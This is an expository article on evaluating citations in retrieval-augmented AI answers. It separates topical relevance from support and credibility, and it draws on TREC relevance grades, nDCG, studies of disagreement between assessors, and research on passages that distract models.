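# Separating source validity from source relevance when evaluating grounded model answers

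## What a citation can get right: relevance, support and credibility

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many of the questions that people used to type into a search engine. Often the model gives a *grounded answer*, which it writes from documents supplied by the user or fetched by a search program, with citations beside its statements so that readers can look them up. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search program fetches documents that match the question and the model writes its answer from them. The link from a statement to its cited source is an *attribution*.

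Readers expect a cited page to support the statement it is attached to, but RAG does not guarantee this. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, point out that a model may answer from what it memorised in training, cite an irrelevant document, or make a claim that the evidence only partly covers. A cited document can also be closely related to a claim and contain no evidence for it. People who evaluate grounded answers therefore have to check, for each citation, whether the source supports the claim or only deals with the same subject. Researchers who evaluate search systems have worked for decades on related problems, such as how to grade a partly useful document and what to do when two judges disagree, but they were studying relevance, not whether a source supports a claim.

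### Three properties

A document is *relevant* to a question if it is about what the user asked. Saracevic (2007), a review of some thirty years of writing on relevance, lists several kinds, including usefulness for the task at hand and fit with what the reader already knows. The kind that matters here is topical relevance, or "aboutness", which is easy to establish. TREC, the yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST, gives a working definition in *Data* (2000), under which a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use information from it. One usable sentence in a long document is enough. The definition doesn't specify which sentence of the report the information would be used for. A document can be relevant to a report on a drug because it gives the right dose, yet provide no evidence of what the drug does to patients.

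A document *supports* a claim if a reader who accepts the document should also accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) tests this by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to [the source], [the claim]." One of its examples is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The paragraph supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age, so support allows for some inference.

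It is harder to settle how much inference a citation may require and still count as support. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, imagine a user who asks whether a company is doing well, based on its quarterly report. The answer depends on what counts as doing well, which the report does not settle. They object that the single label "supported" covers direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, and deduction that needs an extra assumption, and they argue that readers should check the last more closely. Everyone will grant the assumption that a cat is an animal, but some readers won't grant that rising revenue means a healthy company, so two careful judges may disagree about a citation that relies on it.

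*Credibility* is how far a source deserves belief, whatever claim it is cited for. Rieh (2009), in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, names trustworthiness and expertise as its two main components and notes that they do not always occur together: a professor may know the field but be biased, while an honest friend may know nothing about it. Rieh also holds that people judge credibility from their own knowledge and experience, so it does not reside in the document. This makes credibility awkward to score. Judging support takes little more than the claim and the document, but judging credibility requires information from outside the document, such as who wrote it, who paid for the work and whether anyone has repeated it.

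Support and credibility together make up *source validity*. A source can have either one without the other, so an evaluation should always report them as two findings. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separate them, using a test that takes the source as given and leaves "source quality" to other measures. However, Rieh recounts that library researchers long treated credibility as one of the criteria people use to judge relevance, so a "relevant" label from an older study of users may partly reflect credibility.

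Whether a claim is true is also a separate question from whether the cited source supports it. The Miami Herald reported on an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results, in which more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not fully support them.

### One claim and four sources

This example and all its numbers are invented. A user asks whether Drug X prevents strokes in older people, and a model answers, "Drug X halves the risk of stroke in people over 65." The model might cite any of these four documents.

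- The *halving trial* is a sound experiment on 20,000 people over 65. Among the half who took a placebo there were 200 strokes, and among the half who took Drug X there were 100.
- The *review* is a careful article by specialists on how Drug X works, its doses and its side effects. It mentions stroke prevention as a use of the drug and gives no figure for the size of the effect.
- The *blog post* is anonymous and cites nothing. Its author writes that Drug X cuts strokes by half in the over-65s.
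- The *15-percent trial* is as large and as sound as the halving trial, and ran for longer. There were 400 strokes on placebo and 340 on Drug X, a fall of 15 percent, with a margin of error from about 2 to 26 percent.

| Source | Relevant to the question? | Supports the claim? | Credible? | Contradicts the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review | Yes | No | Yes | No |
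| Blog post | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 15-percent trial | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A citation to the review is a case of *on-topic non-support*, meaning that the document is relevant but does not support the claim. This is easy to miss because experts wrote the review, it covers the right drug, and it contains the word "stroke". Readers will notice that the figure is missing only if they look for it.

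The blog post will probably cause more disagreement, because many people would hesitate to write "yes" under support for a page they would never trust. "Yes" is still correct, since support means only that a reader who accepted the post would have to accept the claim. If an assessor writes "no" because the post isn't credible, anyone who later sees the score can't tell whether the problem was support or credibility. The two problems also need different fixes. An editor who finds the blog post behind the claim should look for a better source for the same figure, while an editor who finds the review there has so far no reason to believe the figure at all. A single "validity" score would hide this difference by giving both citations one point out of two.

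Neither the review nor the 15-percent trial supports the claim, but the trial contradicts it and so gives a reason to reject it, while the review gives no reason to believe or doubt it. A supported-or-not label hides this difference. Some schemes preserve it. Sarkar and colleagues mention AttrScore, which has separate labels for statements that the source supports, statements that go beyond the source, and statements that the source contradicts.

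Whether a source contradicts a claim also depends on the claim's exact wording. If the model had written only that Drug X lowers the risk of stroke in people over 65, the trial that found a 15 percent fall would support the claim. If that trial had been much smaller, with a margin of error wide enough to include a 50 percent fall, it would be inconclusive about whether the drug halves the risk.

The table covers citations one at a time, so it does not show what evidence a model left out. A model that cites the halving trial but not the 15-percent trial gets full marks for its citation, although a fair answer would have mentioned both.

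### Why relevance is a poor stand-in for support

All four sources have "yes" in the relevance column, so we can't use relevance to tell the good citation from the bad ones. This will be typical of real answers, because retrieval selects for relevance. Saracevic describes most search systems as indexing documents by their words and matching those words with the words of the query to try to establish topical relevance. Newer systems also compare meanings, but they still rank documents by how well they match the query. Nearly every page the model can cite will therefore be on topic, whether or not it supports the model's claim.

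When preparing their data, Yeginbergen and colleagues removed about 850 examples from two standard question sets because the documents gave background on the topic but no explicit statement supporting the answer. One question was who won the Battle of Philippi in the American Civil War. Its document was a short biography of Thomas Armstrong Morris, a Union general who fought in that campaign. The biography is relevant to the question, but it does not give the winner.

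*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a subtler case. An AI research agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the damping of seismic waves at the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle to the minerals in the rock there. The studies it cited concern the same damping at the same depth, but they link it to temperature. The numbers the agent took from them were real, so a judge who compared only topics, or even figures, would have passed the citation.

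Another hypothetical example shows how badly a judge of this sort can do. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, of which 95 are on topic. Sixty citations support their claims, and all 60 are on topic.

| | Supports the claim | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| Off topic | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose that of 100 citations, 60 support their claims, 35 are on topic but don't support their claims, and 5 are off topic. A judge that marks a citation "supported" whenever the page is on topic would be right 65 times, only 5 more than a judge that marked everything "supported" without opening a page. It would catch the 5 off-topic citations but miss the other 35 failures, and it would report a support rate of 95 percent when the true rate is 60 percent.

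*Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement between two judges beyond chance, shows the weakness more clearly. This judge would agree with the truth 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59 of the time by chance, and it actually agrees 0.65 of the time. Kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, which gives (0.65 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

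This judge would detect fewer failures as retrieval improved. If the search program replaced the five off-topic pages with relevant ones that still failed to support their claims, the judge would report 100 percent support and detect no failures. It also couldn't distinguish the original system from a rival with 95 pages on topic but only 30 that support their claims, because both would get the same score. These invented figures are plausible, since *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports relevance above 80 percent and support between 39 and 77 percent for the leading commercial models.

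Relevance is still useful. *RWGBench* (2026), a test of how well models write the related-work sections of scientific papers, scores topical relevance separately from support and treats it as a "necessary but insufficient signal for citation quality". That seems about right, since an off-topic page rarely supports the claim it is cited for. A relevance check is therefore a quick way to remove the worst citations.

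One result seems to point the other way. When Yeginbergen and colleagues had a model rate citations from 1 to 5 for support and, separately, for relevance, the average for support was slightly higher. However, their systems copied out a passage from the source along with each claim, and the researchers warn that producing the two together probably makes them more alike, whether or not the passage supports the claim. The model also rated relevance to the claim rather than to the user's question. Evaluators often define relevance this way, and it makes little difference as long as the claim answers the question. But if the claim is off topic, a page can match it perfectly and still be irrelevant to what the user asked.

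### How search researchers keep score

Much of the vocabulary for judging sources comes from search evaluation. Clough and Sanderson, in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections*, trace the method to experiments at Cranfield in England between 1958 and 1966, and credit TREC, which began in 1992, with making it popular. The method's central tool is the *test collection*, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of questions (TREC calls them topics), and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which question. A system's output for all the questions is called a *run*. The people who judge relevance are called *assessors*, and they often wrote the questions themselves. Since nobody can read every document for every question, TREC's assessors read only a pool of the documents that the participating systems ranked highest. Scorers often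 count everything outside the pool as not relevant.

Two scores are calculated from the judgments. *Precision* is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Evaluators of grounded answers later adopted both terms but defined them by support instead of relevance.

Judgments of support are harder to reuse than judgments of relevance. Questions and documents in a test collection stay fixed, so an assessor can judge the relevance of a pair once and researchers can use that judgment for decades. A judgment of support applies to the particular sentence a model wrote, so someone has to read the source again when another model writes a different sentence. Sparing people this repeated reading is a large part of the appeal of the *LLM judge*, a language model that does the assessor's work.

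Search researchers have tested LLM judges on relevance, where they have plenty of human judgments for comparison. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, gave four small open models passages that TREC assessors had already judged. When choosing between relevant and not relevant, the models were more generous than the assessors on 19 to 45 percent of the passages, depending on the model and the year of the data, and stricter on only 2 to 11 percent. Their confidence averaged over 95 percent on both right and wrong verdicts, so it did not help identify errors. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best available, so the rates themselves may not carry over to a stronger judge. The direction of the error is worrying because a system that treats relevance as support already accepts too many citations, and a generous judge would make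 it accept more.

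## The "related" grade in TREC relevance scales

Yu and colleagues' finding that a model judged relevance too generously depends on the threshold TREC's assessors had already set. TREC has changed that threshold over the years. Its early collections graded documents only as relevant or not relevant, and one usable sentence was enough to make a document relevant. The Cranfield experiments of the 1960s had used a finer scale, from a complete answer down to a document of no interest, with a middle grade for useful background. But precision and recall need only a yes or a no, so researchers who collected finer grades usually merged them into two before scoring.

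Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, objected that binary scoring that counts marginal documents as relevant gives a system the same credit for them as for excellent ones. A sloppy search program and a very good one can then get similar scores.

### How many relevant documents were marginal

Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, reported on a project that measured the problem by judging TREC documents again, for 38 topics, on a four-point scale. Six master's students in information studies read the documents that TREC's assessors had accepted, mixed with about 5 percent of those they had rejected. The students didn't know how many of each were in the pile. They called a document marginally relevant if it only pointed to the topic and contained no more information than the topic statement itself. A fairly relevant document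 added something to the statement, and a highly relevant one covered the topic exhaustively. Järvelin and Kekäläinen give the counts:

| Students' grade | Documents TREC had accepted | Documents TREC had rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 691 (25%) | 2,780 (94%) |
| Marginally relevant | 1,004 (36%) | 134 (5%) |
| Fairly relevant | 724 (26%) | 40 (1%) |
| Highly relevant | 353 (13%) | 11 (under 1%) |
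| Total | 2,772 | 2,965 |

Sormunen reports that about 50 percent of the documents the students accepted as relevant were marginal. Of the documents TREC had judged relevant, the students rated 36 percent marginal and another 25 percent irrelevant, so about three in five gave the reader little or nothing beyond the question. Some of the 25 percent probably reflects the change of judges, since the students were somewhat stricter and any two assessors will disagree about some documents. But the students saw only a small sample of the documents TREC had rejected, and they graded most of the ones they accepted as marginal. A full re-reading might well have found a marginal share above one half.

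### Discounted cumulative gain

Grades are of little use without a score that uses them. Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed one based on a person reading down a list of results. Each document adds a *gain* that depends on its grade, and the sum of the gains is the *cumulative gain*. If the first three documents have grades 3, 2 and 3, and the gain equals the grade, the cumulative gain after the third document is 8.

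Readers often stop early, so a good document far down the list is worth less to them. *Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) therefore divides each gain by a logarithm of the document's rank. The original version used the base-2 logarithm of the rank and started discounting at the third document. Researchers now commonly use the logarithm of the rank plus one:

DCG = gain₁ / log₂(2) + gain₂ / log₂(3) + gain₃ / log₂(4) + …

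The logarithmic discount grows slowly with rank, so in the original version a document at rank 1,024 still keeps a tenth of its value. Dividing the total by the score of the best possible ordering gives *normalised* DCG (nDCG), which runs from 0 to 1 and lets researchers average scores across questions with different numbers of good documents.

The formula doesn't fix the value of each grade. Järvelin and Kekäläinen concede that any choice of gain values is "inherently quite arbitrary", but they point out that treating all relevant documents as equal is also arbitrary, and harder to defend. They tested several choices on five TREC runs, using 20 of the re-judged topics. When every relevant document earned 1 point, run A scored slightly higher than run C, with nDCG of 0.292 against 0.287. When a marginal document earned 1 point, a fairly relevant one 10 and a highly relevant one 100, run C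 led by 0.236 to 0.211. Twenty topics is a small sample, and this swap was not statistically significant, but Voorhees had found the same kind of reordering in TREC's web track when she varied the weight of highly relevant pages from 1 to 1,000. Järvelin and Kekäläinen advise scoring systems under several weightings to see whether the order holds.

TREC was slow to adopt graded relevance. According to NIST's *Main Web Relevance Judgments*, assessors for the 2000 web track used three levels, but the official scores still reduced them to two.

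### The passage scale of the Deep Learning Track

The TREC Deep Learning Track, which began in 2019, tests search programs with large amounts of human-labelled training data. One of its tasks is to find short passages that answer a question. The *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) defines the four grades that assessors use for this task. A "perfectly relevant" passage (grade 3) is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A "highly relevant" passage (grade 2) has some answer, though it may be unclear or buried in other material. An "irrelevant" passage (grade 0) has nothing to do with the query. A "related" passage (grade 1) "seems related to the query but does not answer it".

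The biography of Thomas Armstrong Morris, which Yeginbergen and colleagues removed from their data, would presumably get a 1 for the question of who won the Battle of Philippi. A related passage like this may contain a lot of information but not the answer, whereas Sormunen's marginal documents add nothing to the question's own wording. Assessors won't always agree on whether an answer is buried in a passage or missing from it. Modern topics also often lack a written description of the user's need, which, according to *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), affects how far assessors agree.

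Binary measures such as precision need a cut-off. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) puts it between 1 and 2 for passages, so a passage graded 1, or "related", counts as a failure. The track's document task has its own four-point scale, on which 1 means "relevant" and counts as a success. Anyone who reuses the passage data and overlooks this difference will credit a system for passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. NIST's *2021 Deep Learning Track* (2022) warns users that "related" is "actually NOT Relevant" and tells them either to change a setting in the scoring program or to use a modified file in which every 1 has become a 0.

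However, NIST also tells users to keep the full grades for nDCG, the measure Craswell and colleagues use to compare the submitted runs. A related passage therefore adds to a run's nDCG score but not to its precision.

### Four related passages against one answer

How much a grade 1 passage adds to the score depends on the gain assigned to that grade. Suppose two search programs each return four passages for the same question. The *related list* has four grade 1 passages, none of which answers the question. The *answer list* has one perfect passage (grade 3) in second place and three irrelevant ones.

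If the gain equals the grade, the related list scores 1/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 + 1/2.322 = 2.56. The answer list scores 3/1.585 = 1.89, so the program that found no answer gets the higher score.

Many researchers instead set the gain to 2^grade − 1, which leaves a related passage at 1 point and raises a perfect one from 3 to 7. The related list still scores 2.56, but the answer list now scores higher, at 7/1.585 = 4.42.

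| Gain | Related list | Answer list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the grade | 2.56 | 1.89 |
| 2^grade − 1 | 2.56 | 4.42 |
| 1 for grades 2 and 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Normalising doesn't change the order, because both lists are for the same question and their scores are divided by the same number. The original discount doesn't change it either, giving 3.13 for the related list and 3.00 for the answer list when the gain equals the grade. With the modern discount, the order reverses once the gain for a perfect passage is more than 4.06 times the gain for a related one, so the choice of gain determines how much being on topic counts.

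For some purposes the related list is better. A student starting an essay may get more from four pieces of background than from one precise fact. But a model that has to answer the question and cite a source can't use any of the four, because a passage that doesn't contain the answer can't support it.

### Grades for long questions

TREC's newer track for grounded answers keeps a "related" grade and changes the grades above it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes questions several sentences long, called narratives. One asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. No short passage could answer all of that. The organisers had language models split each narrative into at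 most ten simpler sub-narratives, which people then checked and edited. The assessor's grade depends on how many sub-narratives a passage addresses.

| Grade | Deep Learning Track, passages | TREC 2025 RAG Track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| 1 | Related: on topic, no answer | Related: general information, addresses no part specifically |
| 2 | Highly relevant: an unclear or buried answer | Relevant: addresses one part |
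| 3 | Perfectly relevant: the exact answer | Highly relevant: addresses two or three parts |
| 4 | (not used) | Perfectly relevant: addresses four or more parts |

Grade 1 means much the same on both scales. Above it, the Deep Learning scale measures how well a passage answers the question, while the 2025 scale mostly measures how many parts of the question it covers, so "perfectly relevant" means different things in the two tracks. On the 2025 scale, a passage that gives the definitive account of athletes' pay and nothing else gets a 2, and one that deals adequately with four of the parts gets a 4.

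The organisers also had language models grade passages, but their instructions make grade 1 ambiguous. They told the models to ignore parts of the narrative that a passage only mentions, which is a sensible way to avoid rewarding passages just for being on topic. They then told the models to deduct one grade if a passage includes some irrelevant material and two if it includes a lot. A passage that fully answers one part but includes a little irrelevant material would fall from 2 to 1, the same grade as passages that answer nothing, so a passage these models label "related" could still contain a usable answer.

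Related passages also affect how the track scores answers. The automatic procedure decides what a complete answer should contain by collecting key facts, called nuggets, from every document graded 1 or higher. This makes some sense, because a general passage on sport may well include a fact that belongs in a broad answer. But it also lets documents that address no part of the question help determine what counts as a good answer. The track ranks retrieval runs by nDCG over the first 30 results, among other measures, so the gain assigned to each grade matters here too.

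### How related passages mislead models

The discount in DCG assumes a person who reads from the top and loses interest. That person wastes a little time on a related passage and moves on. A language model receives all the passages together and may build its answer on the wrong one. In that case the passage does harm, and even a gain of zero is too high.

Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) found that a model's answers got worse when they added passages that were close to the question but lacked the answer, but not when they added random passages. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Distracting Effect*. They gave a model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway.

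They then put a distracting passage beside one that did contain the answer. Across seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a strongly distracting passage (an effect above 0.8) cut accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points. The largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent. Weakly distracting passages did less damage. Better search didn't solve the problem. Among the passages without the answer, those the search program ranked higher were more distracting, and re-ranking the results with a second program made the top ones even more distracting.

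Some related passages are more likely to mislead a model than others. Amiraz and colleagues also had a model write four kinds of distracting passages, and those that merely discussed a related topic were the least distracting. For example, when the question was when Abraham Lincoln was born, the passage gave the birth date of his son Robert. The most distracting kind, on average, gave a wrong answer but hedged about whether it was true. A TREC assessor could give both kinds a 1, so the grade doesn't separate passages that a model usually ignores from those that often mislead it.

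*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) isolates one kind of related but unhelpful passage, which states a true fact about the wrong year, place or person. For example, if the question is about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the passage gives the correct figure for 1 January 2016. A matching false passage assigns the 2016 figure to 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer. The researchers gave 959 multiple-choice questions to six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and looked at those each model answered correctly without a passage.

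| Passages supplied | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True, but about something else, plus the right passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the right passage | 21.0% |

One model was misled far more often than the rest, and without it the average in the first row falls to about 21 percent. In a separate test, the models recognised only 62 percent of these passages as not applying to the question, although every passage stated its year, place or subject. Even when they had judged a passage correctly, they chose the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the wrong answers from true but misplaced facts, mostly because the models declined to answer instead. The same instruction reduced the share of correct answers from 57 to 7 percent.

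The loss in the third row looks much milder than those Amiraz and colleagues found, but the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues used single sentences that spelled out the year or place. For the rows that include the right passage, they kept only questions that the model could answer both from memory and from that passage. Amiraz and colleagues picked their strongly distracting passages because they misled models. Wang and colleagues suspect that their own test understates the problem, because real retrieved pages are long and often leave the date or place implicit. All the models in both studies are much weaker than the best current ones, and *MisleadQA* switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model had it, so the rates may not carry over to current models.

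The last row concerns credibility. A false passage about the right year would get a high relevance grade and fully support the wrong answer. The correct passage only partly undid its effect. The models still chose the wrong answer 38 percent of the time when the false passage came first, compared with 4 percent when it came second.

### Do relevance grades predict good answers?

If related passages sometimes mislead the model, a list with a high nDCG may not lead to a good answer. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found a "positive but small" correlation between the nDCG of the retrieved passages and their usefulness to the model. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) compared nDCG with answer quality on 2,724 questions, keeping the model fixed and changing only how a program ordered and filtered five candidate passages. It found that relevance was an unreliable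 guide to answer quality, and more so when the model received several passages instead of one.

*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models and found a more striking result. Each model saw one document with the answer, plus either four random documents or four that a search program had retrieved. Among the questions where only one of the two mixtures led to a correct answer, relevance correlated with accuracy at about −0.5, meaning the more relevant mixture was the successful one less than a quarter of the time. This correlation excludes questions where both mixtures succeeded or both failed, so it doesn't show how often relevance does harm overall. Both mixtures also already contained the answer. In ordinary use, a search program has to find that document first, and relevance helps with that.

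*Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It scores retrieval by nuggets, the separate facts that a good answer needs, and finds that these scores reliably predict the quality of the final answer, although the link can weaken in systems that search repeatedly or have many steps. The studies used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Plausibly, a model benefits from passages that contain the facts it needs, and a general relevance grade only loosely reflects whether a passage contains them.

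*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) changes the formula. Its measure, UDCG, has one term for passages that help the model and another for passages that distract it. The simpler version gives the distracting term a third of the weight, drops the discount for rank, and takes plain averages. The four related passages in the related list can take points away under UDCG, whereas they can only add points under DCG.

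Even a perfect measure of this kind would rate passages for a question, whereas a citation has to support a particular sentence. Upadhyay and colleagues use the same passage in their examples of relevance and support. It covers college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport, and it gets the top grade, 4 ("perfectly relevant"), for the narrative about sport and society. They then compare it with three sentences a model might write in reply. It fully supports a general sentence saying that the impact of sport involves pay, inclusion, culture and business. It partly supports one about Jackie Robinson's breakthrough in baseball and the racial inequality that remains. It doesn't support a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship, so a model that cited it there would leave the sentence unsupported despite the passage's top relevance grade.

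## The TREC-4 experiment on disagreement between assessors

People can disagree about whether a document is relevant. Sormunen's students rejected a quarter of the documents that TREC's assessors had accepted. Such disagreement also ended the first recorded test of search systems, which Saracevic (2008) describes in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*. In the early 1950s, two rival groups each indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests, and judged the results. Even after considering each other's lists, the groups agreed only 31 percent of the time. Researchers concluded that a test should have one judge per question, which avoids the argument but leaves the scores dependent on that judge.

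*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested how much the choice of assessor matters. Ellen Voorhees, who worked at NIST, first published the study as a conference paper (Voorhees, 1998). It is the main reason search researchers still trust collections with one assessor per topic.

### Three judges for each topic

The experiment used the topics and runs from TREC-4, the fourth yearly round. By then, the person who wrote a topic also judged its documents, typically about 1,500 of them, according to Voorhees and Harman's *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)* (1998). The TREC-4 topics were only a sentence long, so anyone other than the author had to guess part of what the author wanted.

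Voorhees had two more TREC assessors judge each topic independently. According to NIST's *Experiment 1*, 14 assessors took part. The new assessors read up to 200 documents that the topic's author had accepted and up to 200 that the author had rejected. Voorhees dropped one of the 49 topics because a new assessor found nothing relevant to it, leaving 48.

Voorhees measured agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents that both assessors accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. If one assessor accepts 100 documents, another accepts 80, and 60 are on both lists, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Overlap ignores documents that both reject, which makes sense for search because most documents are irrelevant to any given question and agreeing to reject them is easy.

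*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) re-analysed the data and reports that Voorhees found overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 between the topic's author and the two new assessors. Saracevic puts the overlap among all three at about 0.30.

Even these figures overstate the agreement, because the new assessors re-read 91 percent of the documents that the author had accepted but only 14 percent of those the author had rejected. They would have accepted some of the rejected documents they never saw, and each of these would have lowered the overlap. When the 2012 re-analysis estimated agreement for the whole pool, the two figures fell to 0.30 and 0.35.

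### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who accept nearly everything will have high overlap even if they read nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance. In the earlier 100-citation example, kappa was only about 0.15 for the judge who marks a citation "supported" whenever the page is on topic.

The estimates in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* are detailed enough to work out kappa for the TREC-4 assessors too. Here B and C are the two new assessors.

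| Pair of judges | Raw agreement | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic's author and assessor B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Topic's author and assessor C | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| On-topic judge and the truth | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Raw agreement makes the TREC-4 assessors look almost interchangeable because the author judged about 92 percent of the pool irrelevant and the assessors mostly agreed about that. Overlap makes the on-topic judge look about twice as good as trained assessors, even though that judge can't tell a supporting page from any other page on the subject. Kappa gives the more sensible order here, but it also depends on how common each answer is, so comparisons between datasets are rough.

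### How the rankings changed

Any one of the three assessors could have been the official one for a topic. Choosing one for each of the 48 topics gives 3^48 possible sets of judgments, about 8 × 10^22, so Voorhees had to work with a sample. She also built a set that counted a document as relevant if any assessor had accepted it, and another that counted it only if all three had.

She scored the 33 TREC-4 runs against each set by *mean average precision*. A system's average precision on one topic is the precision at the rank of each relevant document, averaged over all the relevant documents, with zero for any the system missed. The system's score is the mean over all topics. For most systems, the highest and lowest scores across the sets differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

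To compare the resulting rankings, Voorhees used *Kendall's tau*. It looks at every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one assessor's judgments rank four systems A, B, C, D and another's rank them A, C, B, D. Only one of the six pairs, B and C, changes order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

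The average tau in the experiment was 0.938, according to NIST's *Consistency*, a slide from a talk on the study. Thirty-three systems make 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that about 16 pairs changed order. Assessors who shared fewer than half of their relevant documents still produced nearly the same ranking of the systems.

### Why scores moved and rankings held

All the systems answer the same topics and are scored against the same list of relevant documents. When a stricter assessor removes a document from the list, every system that had found it loses credit for it. Much of the change in scores is therefore common to all the systems and doesn't alter their order.

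The rest of the change varies by both system and topic. Changing assessors may help a system on one topic and hurt it on the next. Suppose that it moves the gap between two systems by about 0.2 on a typical topic, up or down at random. Over 48 topics, the average gap would move by about 0.2/√48, or 0.03. Changing assessors would therefore almost never reverse a lead of 0.10, but it could easily reverse a lead of 0.01.

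The older studies that Saracevic reviews fit this explanation. A 1992 study compared ways of representing documents on 100 questions, using four sets of judgments, and found no noticeable difference in the averages but many differences on individual questions. A 1996 study had only seven questions, and the ranking of its two search techniques depended on whose judgments the researchers used. Saracevic suggests that averaging may explain the stability, but warns that swaps in ranking do occur.

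Voorhees made the same distinction between comparisons and scores in a later set of slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, calling the absolute score "not meaningful", partly because it changes when the assessor does.

The result has held up fairly well. Voorhees repeated the test with 74 runs from TREC-6, using judgments that a team at the University of Waterloo had made for its own purposes. The overlap was 0.33 and the rankings were again stable. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated it on passages from the 2019 Deep Learning Track in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), with two new judges for each of 43 questions. When they reduced the four grades to relevant or not, kappa between the new judges and the official ones was only about 0.3, but tau was still about 0.9.

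Their judges often disagreed about how much information a passage needed to count as relevant. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", neither judge misread anything, but one accepted passages that mentioned in a general way that the airport is near Paris, while the other rejected most passages that gave no travel details.

However, search programs built on language models, or trained on their output, changed places in the rankings more than the rest. Some pairs swapped often despite a large gap in their scores. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the opinions of its original assessors. Since programs like these now supply many of the documents behind grounded answers, Voorhees's figure of 0.938 probably overstates how stable their rankings are.

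### Judges who err in the same direction

The TREC-4 assessors were all trained and experienced. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) studied the effect of using less qualified judges. Their "gold" judges were experts in the task who had written the topics, their "silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and their "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written the topics. Agreement between the groups was low. The differences in scores and rankings were small but consistent, and they concluded that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for experts.

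Carterette and Soboroff (2010) studied assessors who make large, systematic mistakes in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*. They found that the errors had little effect on averages but could have a large effect on the ranking of systems. The 2012 re-analysis adds that simulated "liberal" assessors, who accept too many documents, caused the damage, while "conservative" ones left the rankings stable. A plausible reason is that irrelevant documents are so numerous. In the TREC-4 pool, an assessor who wrongly accepted 5 percent of the irrelevant documents would add more than one false document to the list for every two relevant ones, while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of the relevant documents would barely change the list.

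Leniency distorts citation scores in the same way when it benefits one system more than another. In this invented comparison, System A is the earlier 100-citation example.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 60 | 70 |
| On topic, does not support the claim | 35 | 10 |
| Off topic | 5 | 20 |
| True support rate | 60% | 70% |
| Rate from a judge that gets 10% wrong at random | 58% | 66% |
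| Rate from a judge that accepts anything on topic | 95% | 80% |

Random errors narrow System B's lead from 10 points to 8 but don't reverse it. The on-topic judge puts System A ahead by 15 points. A less lenient judge that catches every off-topic page also puts System A ahead if it accepts more than 40 percent of the on-topic failures. Adding more questions reduces the effect of random errors, but it makes a lenient judge's wrong ranking look more certain.

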